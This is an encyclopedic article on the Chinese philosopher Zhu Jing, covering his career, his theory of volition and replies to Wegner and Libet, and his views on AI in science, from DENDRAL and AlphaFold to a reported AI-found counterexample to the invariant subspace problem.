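# Zhu Jing on the Philosophy of AI, Machine Consciousness and Machine Ethics

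## Who is Zhu Jing, and what has he published?

Zhu Jing (朱菁) is a Chinese philosopher at Xiamen University who works on the mind, human action and the philosophy of science. He took his first degree in computer science before turning to philosophy. His English papers, which he signs Jing Zhu, deal mostly with the will, or what goes on in a person between deciding to do something and doing it. He has also lectured on the philosophical problems raised by artificial intelligence (AI) and on its use in scientific research.

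### Career

The fullest account of Zhu's education is Southeast University's *October 27th Speech* (2017), a notice for one of his lectures. He studied computer science and technology at the University of Science and Technology of China, then took a master's degree in philosophy at the graduate university of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state body that runs many of China's research institutes. He did his doctorate at the University of Waterloo in Canada. The notice doesn't date these degrees, but the author's note to his only monograph, *The Conative Mind* (2012), puts the doctorate in 2003. That spring he presented his work at conferences in Atlanta, Cleveland and Pasadena.

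He also made postdoctoral visits to the philosophy department of Florida State University and the Institute of Cognitive Neuroscience at the University of London. The notice gives no dates for them. Both visits suit his interests, since Alfred Mele, a philosopher of action whose books Zhu discusses at length, works in the Florida State department, and Zhu's own account of the will draws on brain research.

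His first employer was the Academy's graduate university, where he worked from 1994 to 1997 and again from 2003 to 2006. Zhu's *Intention and Volition* (2004) lists his affiliation as the Academy's graduate school in Beijing, which agrees with the second period. He then became a professor at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, in both its philosophy department and its Institute of Logic and Cognition. Southeast University gives no years for this post, but he had arrived by spring 2007, when Zhu's *Mental Action and Causalism* appeared with the Sun Yat-sen affiliation. He was still there when the monograph came out in May 2012. By October 2017 he had moved to Xiamen, where he was dean of the College of Humanities.

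By November 2025 he held one of Xiamen's own senior titles, Nanqiang Distinguished Professor, according to the Advanced Institute of Humanities and Social Sciences at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, which had invited him to speak (AI-HSS, 2025). He is also an affiliated professor at his old graduate university, now the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its *Jing ZHU* page gives a Xiamen e-mail address for him and lists his specialisms as philosophy of science, philosophy of mind, epistemology (the theory of knowledge) and cognitive science.

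AI-HSS lists Zhu as standing director of the Chinese Modern Foreign Philosophy Society and as director of two specialist committees, one for analytic philosophy and one for epistemology. Analytic philosophy, the dominant tradition in English-speaking universities, relies on explicit argument and the close analysis of concepts. Zhu is also deputy director of the philosophy of science committee in the Chinese Society for Dialectics of Nature and of the committee for the philosophy of engineering. "Dialectics of nature", a phrase from Friedrich Engels, is the traditional Chinese label for the philosophy of science and technology. In 2017 he was vice-chairman of the epistemology society and apparently an ordinary member of the analytic philosophy committee he now directs, though the Southeast University notice gives the membership in a garbled translation.

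### Two other scholars named Jing Zhu

The name "Jing Zhu" on a title page could refer to many people, because romanised Chinese names omit the characters and usually the tones. Two of these people are easy to mistake for the Xiamen philosopher.

One namesake is a professor of philosophy at East China Normal University in Shanghai. She writes her name 朱晶, with a different second character pronounced the same way. The author's note to Zhu and Zhang (2022), *The Division of Cognitive Labor in Citizen Science and Community Science*, lists her fields as the philosophy of scientific practice and of science communication. These are close to his own fields, and the article appeared in the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*, where he was on the editorial board in 2017.

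The overlap matters most for AI. In 2025 she published a paper, with Li Yuhong and Jiang Xuefeng, on new forms of collaboration in the "fifth paradigm" of research, a name for science in which AI takes a leading part. The Xiamen philosopher used the same phrase in a lecture that November, according to AI-HSS (2025), so anyone searching for his views on AI in science is likely to find her paper first. But the paper is hers and is not evidence of his views. East China Normal University lists it on her profile, next to another 2025 paper with Jiang, and it continues her earlier work on how researchers divide their labour.

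The other namesake writes her name with the same two characters, 朱菁, so searching in Chinese returns both people. She is an urban planner who has worked at Northwest University since 2011 on city transport, public health and regional planning, so the subject of a paper is enough to tell her work from his. She left secondary school in 2000, six years after he began work at the Academy.

Subject matter alone is not enough to tell which philosophical papers are Zhu's, so they have to be identified by affiliations and co-authors. Zhu wrote a 2002 paper with Paul Thagard, a philosopher of cognitive science at Waterloo, and thanked him in *Intention and Volition*. He also thanked Andrei Buckareff, an American philosopher of action, in two of the 2004 papers and wrote a 2006 paper with him. These names link the Waterloo student to the author in Beijing, and the note in the monograph links both to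 Guangzhou.

### Publications

In a 2017 notice, Southeast University said Zhu had published more than twenty research articles and book reviews in international journals, and that some had been cited hundreds of times. The citation claim may be exaggerated, since the notice was meant to attract an audience. However, AI-HSS says he has appeared in Elsevier's ranking of highly cited Chinese researchers in philosophy for several consecutive years.

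Ten of the English papers date from 2002 to 2007 and form a single line of research. Most of them concern the difference between what a person does and what merely happens to that person, and several defend the old idea of volition, by which Zhu means the executive mental process that carries an agent from deliberation and decision to bodily action. In *Is conscious will an illusion?* (2004), he disputes the psychologist Daniel Wegner's claim that the experience of willing is an illusion. Philosophie.ch's *Jing Zhu (zhu-j)*, an author profile on a Swiss philosophy site, lists three more papers, including a five-page defence of functionalism from 2006. The evidence that Zhu wrote that defence is less direct than for the other papers, because it rests on the profile, which gives no affiliation for it but lists it beside the paper with Buckareff.

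*The Conative Mind* ("conative" means relating to striving or willing) sets out the theory of volition in 140 pages. LAP Lambert, its German publisher, mainly prints theses and does not peer-review manuscripts. Zhu's journal papers were peer-reviewed, so they are the safer source for his arguments. He has also translated a book titled *Mind* into Chinese for a Shanghai press.

Zhu's record looks different after 2012. Xiamen University's own list, *朱菁 (Jing Zhu)*, has five entries from 2018 to 2021. Only one is in English, a large cross-cultural study of whether people treat a judgement of beauty as something others ought to accept. Two are Chinese journal papers. One is about whether evidence is a mental state, and the other, *Can Philosophy Be Midwife of Scientific Innovation?* (2021), is about whether philosophy can help Chinese science to innovate. The remaining two are newspaper articles,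 one on how analytic philosophy might take a Chinese form and the other on philosophical naturalism, roughly the view that philosophy should learn from the sciences and work alongside them.

PhilPeople's index of the department's work, *Xiamen University Department of Philosophy*, also lists a 2024 survey of analytic philosophers in China. Su Wu is the first author, and Zhu is one of seven co-authors. The survey followed the model of two large surveys in English-speaking countries and found no agreement among the Chinese respondents on most central questions.

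| Year | Work | Where it appeared | What ties it to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | "Emotion and Action", with Thagard | *Philosophical Psychology* | Waterloo co-author |
| 2003 | "Reclaiming Volition" | *Journal of Consciousness Studies* | Zhu cites it as his own |
| 2004 | "Understanding Volition" | *Philosophical Psychology* | the same |
| 2004 | "Locating Volition" | *Consciousness and Cognition* | the same |
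| 2004 | "Intention and Volition" | Cambridge University Press (online) | Academy affiliation |
| 2004 | "Is conscious will an illusion?" | *Disputatio* | Academy affiliation |
| 2004 | "Passive Action and Causalism" | *Philosophical Studies* | Philosophie.ch profile |
| 2006 | "In Defence of Functionalism" | *Philosophia* | the same profile |
| 2006 | "Intentions are Mental States", with Buckareff | *Philosophical Explorations* | the same profile; co-author |
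| 2007 | "Mental Action and Causalism" | journal, vol. 28 | Sun Yat-sen affiliation |
| 2012 | *The Conative Mind* | LAP Lambert | author's note |
| 2018 | "Is Evidence a Mental State?" (in Chinese), with Shu Zhuo | *Studies in Dialectics of Nature* | Xiamen University list |
| 2019 | "De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?", with many others | *Mind & Language* | the same list |
| 2019 | article on analytic philosophy in China (in Chinese) | *Chinese Social Sciences Today* | the same list |
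| 2020 | article on naturalism (in Chinese) | *Chinese Social Sciences Today* | the same list; he cites it in 2021 |
| 2021 | "Can Philosophy Be Midwife of Scientific Innovation?" (in Chinese) | *Bulletin of Chinese Academy of Sciences* | the same list |
| 2024 | "Do analytic philosophers in China think differently?", with seven others | *Asian Journal of Philosophy* | PhilPeople department page |

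None of these seventeen works has AI as its declared subject. The defence of functionalism comes nearest, since functionalism bears on whether anything without a brain could have a mind. Zhu may still have published on AI, because Xiamen's list is plainly incomplete. It omits the papers on volition and the 2024 survey, so an article in Chinese on AI could also be missing. AI-HSS lists the philosophy of AI among his research fields. Two lectures on AI are on record: "Four Basic Issues", which Southeast University announced in 2017, and the 2025 talk at AI-HSS on AI in scientific research.

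Luís Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Jiawei Xu wrote a 2025 paper from Zhu's department on the moral status of AI, published in the *American Philosophical Quarterly*. Xu also worked with Zhu on the survey of Chinese philosophers, so it is easy to attribute the AI paper to Zhu by mistake, but he is not an author and its views can't be taken as his.

### Five terms

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is what it is because of its causal role, not the material it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes this role as the part a state plays in the system to which it belongs. For example, lack of water causes thirst, and thirst leads someone who believes there is juice in the fridge to walk to the kitchen. For a functionalist, any state that plays that causal role, in combination with the person's other states, is thirst.

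If only the job matters, the same mental state could in principle occur in different materials, such as neurons or silicon. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. Alarm clocks are a similar case, since one may be made of springs and cogs and another of software on a phone, yet both wake the sleeper at seven. The claim doesn't settle which materials can do the job. Some can't, and whether silicon can do everything that neurons do is a further question, partly an empirical one.

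The computational theory of mind is more specific than functionalism. It holds that thinking consists of computations, which are rule-governed steps that turn one mental representation, such as a symbol or image, into another. A diner who works out a ten per cent tip starts with a representation of the bill, moves the decimal point and ends with a representation of the tip. On this theory, recognising a face or planning a holiday is the same sort of process, only much longer and mostly unconscious. A functionalist need not accept this theory, because a mental state might have its causal role through processes that are not computations.

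Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, or what it is like to be in a state. A dental patient under local anaesthetic hears the drill, knows what is happening to the tooth and could describe it afterwards, but feels no pain. Functionalists and their critics disagree over whether a complete account of causes and effects would include how pain feels. A person can be confident that functionalism is right about belief and memory but doubt that it is right about pain.

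A being has moral status if its interests matter morally for its own sake. Kicking a neighbour's car wrongs only the neighbour, but most people think kicking the neighbour's dog also wrongs the dog. Philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral status. Many say it is the capacity to suffer, which would make phenomenal consciousness necessary for moral status. Others say it is rationality or the being's relationships with those around it.

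## How does Zhu explain thought, will and action?

Zhu sides with the functionalists in his 2006 paper "In Defence of Functionalism". But functionalists disagree about how to determine a mental state's causal role, and Zhu's papers on the will are the best evidence of his view on that question.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts functionalists into three main groups. Machine-state functionalists compare the mind to a computer program that specifies the next state and the output for every combination of internal state and input. Analytic functionalists work from the meanings of everyday words. For them, wanting coffee is roughly being disposed to order some when a waiter offers it, unless a stronger desire interferes. Psychofunctionalists rely on experimental psychology to discover the causal roles of mental states. Zhu's practice is closest to psychofunctionalism. He defines volition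 by its function, getting a person from deliberating to moving, and then turns to psychology and brain research to find out how it works.

Functionalism also allows for the will, which behaviourism had rejected. Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, treated most talk about the mind as talk about how people are disposed to behave. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he attacked the idea of volition, and Zhu calls the attack "devastating" and blames it for much of the remaining hostility to the idea. But behaviourists like Ryle could not explain why people with the same belief behave differently. A man who expects rain may leave his umbrella at home because he likes getting wet. Functionalists concluded that inner states combine to cause behaviour, which leaves open whether volition is one of the causes.

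### Volition and the gaps in action

Zhu sets out his theory of volition mainly in "Understanding Volition" (2004). In the abstract, he describes volition as "a mediating executive mental process" that bridges the gaps between deliberation, decision and voluntary movement. Psychologists use "executive" for processes that direct other processes, for instance by overriding a habit. The idea of these gaps comes from the American philosopher John Searle, whose *Rationality in Action* (2001) Zhu quotes at length in his reply to Wegner.

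A woman on a jetty is wondering whether to swim across a cold lake. She wants the exercise and a friend is already in the water, but she hates the cold. She can't just wait for these reasons to produce a decision; she has to make up her mind. If she decides to swim, she still has to make herself jump in. Halfway across, her arms ache. Her decision isn't enough to get her to the other side, so she has to keep making an effort until she gets there.

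Zhu holds that the swimmer does something at each of these points, and he calls it volition. He gives special importance to the gap before the decision because philosophers have traditionally located free will there. A free person can choose what to do as well as carry out that choice.

Searle claims that the swimmer's decision is not enough to cause her jump, but this "gap" between them could mean either that something else completes the cause or that nothing does. Zhu looks for volition in the brain, so the natural reading is that beliefs, desires and decisions are only part of the cause and volition supplies the rest. On that reading, volition could have causes of its own, so the theory is compatible with determinism, the view that earlier events fix everything that happens later, and doesn't show that the swimmer could have stayed on the jetty.

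Two philosophers of action, Frederick Adams and Alfred Mele, pose a more immediate challenge. They argued in 1992 that trying can explain everything volition is supposed to explain. Zhu discusses their argument in "Intention and Volition". The dispute is partly about words, since he accepts elsewhere that "trying" is a modern name for much the same thing as volition. But the swimmer only starts trying to swim after she has decided to, whereas Zhu's volition also includes the deciding. He therefore has to show that deciding, starting and persisting are a single process. His evidence is that they share some brain structures and that the brain organises them in an integrated way. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because quite different mental activities can share a brain region.

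### Is volition a mystery, a regress or an illusion?

"Understanding Volition" also answers three sceptical arguments, one of which is that volition is a mystery. Zhu replies that researchers can remove much of the mystery by finding out when and where volitions occur in the brain, an answer he develops in *The Conative Mind*. In *Locating volition*, Zhu (2004) deals with the prefrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate cortex and the supplementary motor area.

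The studies he drew on, listed on PhilArchive's *References in* page for the paper, give some idea of what these regions do. Earl Miller and Jonathan Cohen proposed that the prefrontal cortex keeps goals active and so biases what the rest of the brain does. Damage to both sides of the anterior cingulate may leave patients unable to start a response voluntarily, though Paul Tibbetts, who reviewed the evidence, warned against tying the will to any one structure. The psychologist Bernard Baars pointed out that people can deliberately imitate a slip they have just made. Only the imitation is voluntary, though the behaviour is the same both times, so something else must differ that researchers can look for.

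In a later review, *Human volition*, Haggard also places voluntary action in a brain network. This network includes the parietal cortex, the front of the prefrontal cortex and a region just ahead of the supplementary motor area, and it partly overlaps with Zhu's list. Knowing where a process happens is not enough to explain how it works, but it does answer the charge that science cannot study volition.

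The regress argument is Ryle's. Suppose a movement is voluntary because a volition caused it. If that volition is itself voluntary, an earlier volition must have caused it, and so on without end. If it is not, it is hard to see how it could make the movement voluntary. The argument is especially awkward for Zhu because he counts volitions as mental actions. He can block it by denying that every voluntary act needs a volition before it. The swimmer moves her legs by willing to, but she doesn't do anything else in order to will. Hugh McCann, one of the volitional theorists Zhu cites, took this line. It leaves open what makes the willing something she does rather than something that happens to her.

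Zhu's fullest reply to the claim that volition is an illusion is his paper on Wegner. According to Wegner, people work out that they willed an action in much the same way as they see one billiard ball move another. They feel that they willed the action when a thought comes before it, fits it and is not competing with another obvious cause, even though unconscious processes may have produced both the thought and the action.

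Zhu objects that people can have the experience of willing an action even when the action never happens. He borrows a case from the psychologist William James, in which a patient with an anaesthetised arm closes his eyes and is told to raise the arm while someone holds it still. When the patient opens his eyes, he is astonished that it hasn't moved. Trying to raise it was enough to produce the experience of willing. The case is a problem for Wegner's account of where that experience comes from, but it also partly supports him, because the patient's feeling was a poor guide to whether he had moved. Zhu's best answer is that the patient was right to feel he had tried.

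He also asks why seeing a cause should produce a sense of agency, since nobody watching billiard balls feels that they are moving the balls. Some further mental process seems necessary, and Zhu thinks it is the activity of bridging the gaps. He complains that Wegner's account makes people bystanders to their own actions.

Wegner's evidence came partly from research on automatic processes. In the Stroop effect, for example, people are slow to name the colour of the ink when the word "red" appears in green, because they can't help reading the word. Wegner suggested that most action might be automatic, with conscious will the exception. Zhu replies that typing and driving are largely automatic, yet a person can start them on purpose and stop them at will. Even if conscious control accounts for a small part of mental life, people rely on it to plan, correct mistakes and resist temptation.

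The strongest part of the reply uses Wegner's own comparison of the experience of will to a ship's compass, which shows the heading but doesn't steer. Zhu points out that a pilot steers by the compass, so a broken one can send the ship somewhere else. The experience of will could likewise affect what people do, as part of a larger control system, without directly causing any particular movement. Wegner's conclusion therefore doesn't follow from his comparison, though this doesn't establish that the experience of will actually plays this part. Zhu concludes only that conscious will "may not be" an illusion.

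### Libet's experiment

Wegner's other main source was the work of Benjamin Libet, an American neurophysiologist. In an experiment that Libet and his colleagues published in 1983, participants flexed a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it. They watched a spot moving round a clock face and reported where it had been when they first felt the urge to move. Meanwhile, electrodes on their scalps recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that comes before voluntary movements.

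The reported urge came about 200 milliseconds before the movement. The readiness potential began roughly 300 milliseconds before the urge, according to BioEdge's *Maybe there is free will after all* (2026). In some cases it began up to a second before the urge, according to Big Questions Online's *Can Neuroscientists Measure Free Will?* Libet concluded that unconscious brain activity starts voluntary actions before people consciously intend them.

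Zhu accepted the measurements but called Libet's interpretation "fatally flawed". In "Reclaiming Volition" (2003), he argued that Libet had begun his account too late. The participants had formed a conscious intention when they heard the instructions, and this intention guided everything they did afterwards. Without it, they would not have moved their wrists. Zhu also argued that the participants had reported an urge to move, induced by the instructions, rather than an intention or a decision.

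Both points are persuasive, but the earlier intention doesn't explain why a participant moved when they did, which was what Libet was timing.

Zhu then proposed that "volition" was the best mental term for the brain activity that came before the movement. He drew support from theories that the supplementary motor area helps to start actions. If he is right, the readiness potential is a sign of the person's own will at work, not of something that competes with it. But the readiness potential starts before people report any urge, so volition must start before they are aware of it. This is hard to reconcile with *The Conative Mind*, which describes volition as something by which people "consciously and actively" bridge the gaps. Zhu could say that a volition is conscious because it carries out a conscious intention, even if nobody notices the moment it begins, but that is a weaker kind of consciousness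 than the phrase suggests.

Later research has made Libet's result less threatening, but some of it also counts against Zhu. In *On Measuring the Perceived Onsets of Spontaneous Actions*, Lau, Rogers and Passingham (2006) asked people to time their movements by Libet's clock method. The task increased activity in the cingulate motor area, and the size of the increase correlated with how biased a person's estimate was. Timing a movement may therefore distort the time that people report, so a difference of a few hundred milliseconds is hard to rely on.

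The neuroscientist Aaron Schurger and his colleagues argued that the readiness potential reflects random fluctuations in the brain and does not mark a decision, as Discover's *The Ghost of Libet Returns* explains. Brain activity drifts up and down all the time. If a person has no reason to move at any particular moment, the movement may come when the drift happens to cross a threshold. When researchers align many recordings to the moment of movement and average them, they get a steady rise, although the person had decided nothing when the rise began.

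This supports Zhu's point about the instructions, because random drift would not make anyone flex a wrist unless they had already agreed to. But it undermines his proposal about volition. If the early part of the readiness potential is only drift, it can't be an executive process that carries out a decision.

Other critics doubt that the experiment has much to do with free will. Smith and Stocks (2025), in *The Libet Myth*, object that arbitrary twitches involve no deliberation, long-range planning or moral reasoning. In Zhu's terms, Libet's participants had almost nothing to decide, so the experiment reveals little about the gap between reasons and decision. Zhu had similarly criticized Wegner for largely ignoring the experience of choosing between alternatives.

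### Intention, emotion and passive action

Zhu's reply to Libet depends on an intention that lasts from the instructions to the movement. Zhu and Buckareff's "Intentions are Mental States" (2006) defends the view that this reply requires, that an intention is a state of mind. On a rival view, saying that someone intends to swim describes a coherent pattern in her conduct, and she needn't be in any particular inner state. If that were right, Libet's participants would have had no inner state for Zhu to count among the causes of their movements.

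With Thagard, Zhu also examined the role of emotion in action. *Emotion and action* (Zhu and Thagard 2002) cites research on the amygdala, a brain structure involved in fear, and books by the neurologist Antonio Damasio. Damasio had described patients with frontal lobe damage who reasoned well in tests but made disastrous choices in life, apparently because their emotions no longer guided them. If he was right, emotion helps people make decisions and does not only interfere with them. Later authors drew on the paper in different fields. PhilArchive lists a 2017 review of how emotion affects the preparation and control of movement, and a 2010 model of moral decision-making in human and artificial agents by Wendell Wallach, Stan Franklin and Colin Allen.

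"Passive Action and Causalism" (2004) also deals with emotional behaviour. Zhu argues that the idea of a passive action is coherent, although it sounds contradictory because actions are things people do and passive events are things that happen to them. An example might be a mourner who feels tears coming and lets them fall, despite being able to hold them back. Such cases are a difficulty for causalism, the view that a movement is an action because mental states such as desires and intentions caused it in the right way. Zhu argues that Mele's defence of causalism fails, though he says only that causalism "may" lack the resources to explain passive action.

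Zhu's alternative to causalism follows the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a movement is an action when the person is guiding it. Frankfurt's example is a driver coasting downhill, who does nothing as long as the speed and direction are right but is ready to brake or steer. In 2007 Zhu extended his attack on causalism to purely mental actions, using two cases about mental control.

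Guidance could also help with the question that the regress argument left open, because a volition may belong to the swimmer if she is guiding it, even when no earlier volition set it off. But the volitional theory is incomplete, as passive action shows. The mourner never decided to cry and then carried out the decision, so if her crying is an action, something other than a link between decision and movement must make it one.

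### Computation and naturalism

Neither Zhu's account nor his functionalism commits him to the computational theory of mind. He writes of executive processes and control systems, which could work by computation, but a simple thermostat is also a control system, and it responds to temperature without manipulating symbols.

Zhu translated a book called *Mind* for a Shanghai press, but this leaves his own view of its theory uncertain, because a translator need not agree with a book and a textbook is worth translating for its coverage alone. Southeast University doesn't name the book's author, but it is very probably Thagard's textbook *Mind: Introduction to Cognitive Science*, given the title and the two men's work together. Thagard's central hypothesis is that thinking is best understood in terms of mental representations and computational procedures that operate on them. He compares several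 kinds of representation, including logic, rules, concepts, analogies, images and artificial neural networks. He then considers critics who say that the whole approach neglects emotion, consciousness, the body, the physical environment and the social side of thought. Others say that minds are dynamical systems, which change continuously and don't compute, or that results in mathematics show that human thinking can't be computation. Thagard responds by extending the computational approach rather than abandoning it.

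His method is easier to establish, because in July 2020 he published a newspaper article on naturalism, which Xiamen University lists under a title that means "Taking Science as Teacher: Philosophical Naturalism". He had already used this method in his papers on the will, where he drew on brain research for evidence about a process that philosophers had mostly discussed without experiments. He did not defer to scientists about what their results meant, and he disputed both Libet's and Wegner's interpretations. But his naturalism also requires him to accept correction from science, and Schurger's work gives him a good reason to reconsider whether the readiness potential is volition at all.

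## What does Zhu say about AI in scientific research?

Zhu's fullest recorded discussion of AI is his lecture "From Dendral to AlphaFold", given at AI-HSS on 27 November 2025. The only records of it are his hosts' short summaries in a notice from three days before the lecture and a report from four days after. The report names several of his main ideas without giving his definitions or arguments, so any detailed account of them is partly a reconstruction.

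### DENDRAL and AlphaFold

The DENDRAL program worked out the structure of organic molecules. The Nobel Prize-winning geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum started it at Stanford in the mid-1960s, partly for use on Mars. A radio signal from Mars could take ten minutes to reach Earth, so a lander would have to analyse the soil by itself. Expert systems are programs that apply rules supplied by human specialists, and AI-HSS calls DENDRAL the first one of practical value.

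DENDRAL's evidence came from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules into charged fragments and records their masses. The program listed the structures that a chemical formula allowed and used chemists' rules to discard the unlikely ones. It then predicted how each remaining candidate would break up and compared the prediction with the measurement. For example, the formula C₂H₆O fits both ethanol and dimethyl ether. Ethanol tends to break between its two carbon atoms, which leaves a fragment of mass 31. Dimethyl ether has no bond between carbon atoms, so a strong signal at 31 points to ethanol. Many of DENDRAL's rules were heuristics, or rules of thumb, but a chemist could read and correct each one.

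AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Two of its developers, Hassabis and Jumper, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. In *AI助力科学*, an article for young readers, Hassabis and Jumper (2025) say that scientists had worked on the problem of predicting protein shapes for fifty years.

AlphaFold is a deep neural network. During training, it adjusts millions of numerical weights until its outputs match structures that experimenters have determined. Given a new protein, it compares the sequence with related ones from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network combines these clues with what it learned in training, proposes a shape and runs the proposal through itself again to refine it. Qi and Zhang, in *The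 Impact of AI for Science on Scientific Research Procedures*, describe this as machine conjecture followed by rounds of checking and correction. The checking is internal to the model, though, and only an experiment can show that the protein has that shape.

Leslie (2024) writes in *Artificial Intelligence Could Revolutionize Science* that experimenters had determined about 200,000 protein structures in roughly fifty years, for about $2 billion. By mid-2022, AlphaFold had predicted more than 220 million. According to AI-HSS, Zhu described the change as a qualitative improvement in the efficiency of discovery.

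### A fifth paradigm?

Zhu also said academics were coming to recognise AI for Science as the "fifth research paradigm". The computer scientist Jim Gray had proposed the other four. Empirical science relies on observation and experiment, and theoretical science on general laws such as Newton's. Computational science simulates things that are hard to test directly, such as next week's weather. Data-intensive science looks for patterns in very large datasets.

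This use of "paradigm" is looser than that of the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, whose *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* Zhu cites in his 2021 article. In Kuhn's revolutions a new paradigm replaces an old one, as Copernicus's astronomy replaced Ptolemy's, whereas Gray's paradigms accumulate. AlphaFold, for example, did not make experiments obsolete, and it depended on decades of experimental results for its training.

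The numbering is also open to dispute. Liu and Mitcham, in *Toward Practical Hermeneutics of Fourth Paradigm AI for Science*, place AI in the fourth paradigm, and AlphaFold is certainly data-intensive. A defender of the fifth paradigm could reply that AI now does much of the work of finding patterns and proposing hypotheses, which researchers used to do themselves. But Zhu's own history includes DENDRAL, which chemists were using decades before Gray described data-intensive science, so the fifth paradigm can't simply be science done with AI. It has to involve something that AlphaFold has and DENDRAL lacked.

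### Implicit induction

The best candidate is what Zhu called "implicit induction". Induction means drawing conclusions about new cases from observed ones. AI-HSS says that he contrasted the implicit induction of machine learning with traditional induction, which is explicit and uses concepts.

A chemist might study many spectra and conclude that alcohols tend to break next to the carbon atom that holds the oxygen. This is an explicit induction. Its conclusion is a sentence containing concepts such as "alcohol", and other chemists can test it or ask why it is true. AlphaFold also generalises from known cases to new ones, but its training produces a set of weights and no stated law of folding.

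Zhu's distinction between explicit and implicit induction does not separate machines from people. Meta-DENDRAL, a program the DENDRAL team built in the 1970s, did explicit induction by working out new rules from examples and printing them in a form chemists could read. People also do a lot of implicit induction, as when someone recognises a friend's voice on the phone without being able to say how.

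Both kinds of induction can go wrong, but the limits of an explicit rule are easier to see. A rule about alcohols plainly does not cover other compounds, whereas nobody can read a neural network's limits from its weights. AlphaFold helps by giving a confidence score for each part of a predicted structure, but the score comes from the same network. Qi and Zhang count the network's opacity among AlphaFold's main limitations.

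### Does accurate prediction explain anything?

According to AI-HSS, Zhu said that "learning-based explanation" was supplementing or even challenging classical models of scientific explanation. Those are different claims. In the best-known classical model, proposed by the philosopher Carl Hempel, scientists explain an event by deducing it from laws of nature and the particular circumstances. For example, a pipe burst because it was full of water, the night was freezing and water expands when it freezes. AlphaFold predicts proteins' shapes but supplies no laws from which anyone could deduce them. If its predictions still count as explanations, Hempel's model is at best incomplete.

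There is a good case that they are. Hempel thought that explanation and prediction had the same logical form and differed mainly in whether the event was already known. AlphaFold is also accurate about proteins that were not in its training data, so it must have learned something real about them. In 2022 James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found that it could tell better candidate structures from worse ones even without evolutionary information. They concluded that it had learned an approximation to the physical energy that governs folding. If they are right, the weights contain something like the theory a biophysicist would want, though not in a form anyone can read.

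However, it is easy to predict something without explaining it. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't cause it. AlphaFold's evolutionary clues are similar. If two positions in a protein changed together over millions of years, that is a sign that they touch, but it doesn't pull them together in a cell. AlphaFold also gives the protein's final shape without the steps by which the chain reaches it. Fudan University's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* adds that such tools can't simulate how proteins change over time or model them inside cells. Mengaldo (2025) argues in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science* that the scientific method depends on finding systematic rules or principles, so scientists need to explain the model as well as use it.

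The sceptics have the better argument about folding itself. Even if AlphaFold has learned the relevant physics, that doesn't explain folding to anyone until researchers extract it. But the structures AlphaFold predicts can help to explain other things, such as why a mutation disables an enzyme. The predicted structure may show that the mutation blocks the pocket where the enzyme binds its target. That is an ordinary causal explanation, and AlphaFold has supplied one of its premises. The example supports Zhu's word "supplementing" much better than it supports "challenging".

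*AI as a catalyst for transforming scientific research* also repeats a warning from Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett about an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which scientists who model something with AI overestimate how well they understand it. For example, a biologist with an accurate structure for every protein might wrongly believe that AlphaFold had fully explained how proteins fold.

### An explicit proof from a learned model

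A mathematical result from December 2026, a year after the lecture, settled the invariant subspace problem. It is a useful test of these ideas because a learned model produced an explicit argument.

In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation, or operator, maps at least one line into itself. Mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar holds in the infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces that physicists use for quantum mechanics. A subspace is invariant if the operator keeps every point of the subspace inside it. The exact question was whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. "Bounded" means that the operator can't stretch vectors by more than some fixed factor.

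*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, gives the history of the invariant subspace problem. In 1954 Aronszajn and Smith proved that the answer was yes for compact operators, which resemble finite-dimensional ones. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read showed that the answer was no in Banach spaces, a more general class than Hilbert spaces, but the Hilbert case stayed open. Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a positive answer in 2013 but withdrew it after a gap came to light within days.

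The answer is no. An internal research version of Anthropic's model Claude found a counterexample on 14 November 2026, and the company posted a five-page paper on 2 December. The counterexample is an operator on infinite sequences of complex numbers whose squared magnitudes have a finite sum. Claude built it as the limit of a series of operators, starting from finite-dimensional ones that send every vector to zero when applied enough times. It joined copies of the same block with small perturbations as the dimensions grew. The proof assumes that the limit has an invariant subspace of the required kind and derives a contradiction.

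Anthropic also published the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild that passed three proof checkers. Proof checkers don't test whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended, so the auditors unpacked the definitions and confirmed that the theorem was about Hilbert spaces. When they removed the word "closed" from the statement, the proof failed, as it should have, because the altered statement is false.

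Anyone who doubts one of AlphaFold's structures has to do an experiment or rely on its past accuracy. Readers can accept Claude's counterexample without trusting Claude, because they can inspect the whole argument. Claude presumably found the proof using patterns as implicit as AlphaFold's, but the proof itself is as explicit as any mathematician's. Implicit induction may therefore describe how AI systems find results, but not the results themselves. Mathematics is a favourable case, since biologists can't deduce a protein's shape from axioms.

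People may still want to understand a proof after it has been checked. The mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step explanation of Claude's construction for human readers. The physicist Iulia Georgescu writes more generally in *Science Needs Scientists* that discovery "is not the same as understanding".

The case also bears on Zhu's last reported theme, which was how AI might restructure the scientific community as a tool or a "collaborator". AI-HSS does not record which description he preferred. DENDRAL was clearly a tool, since chemists supplied both its rules and its problems. Claude seems closer to a collaborator. While working on the problem, it read a construction from an OpenAI result of the previous month on a weaker question, and it connected the blocks differently. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the wording, and the paper is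 signed "Claude, Anthropic".

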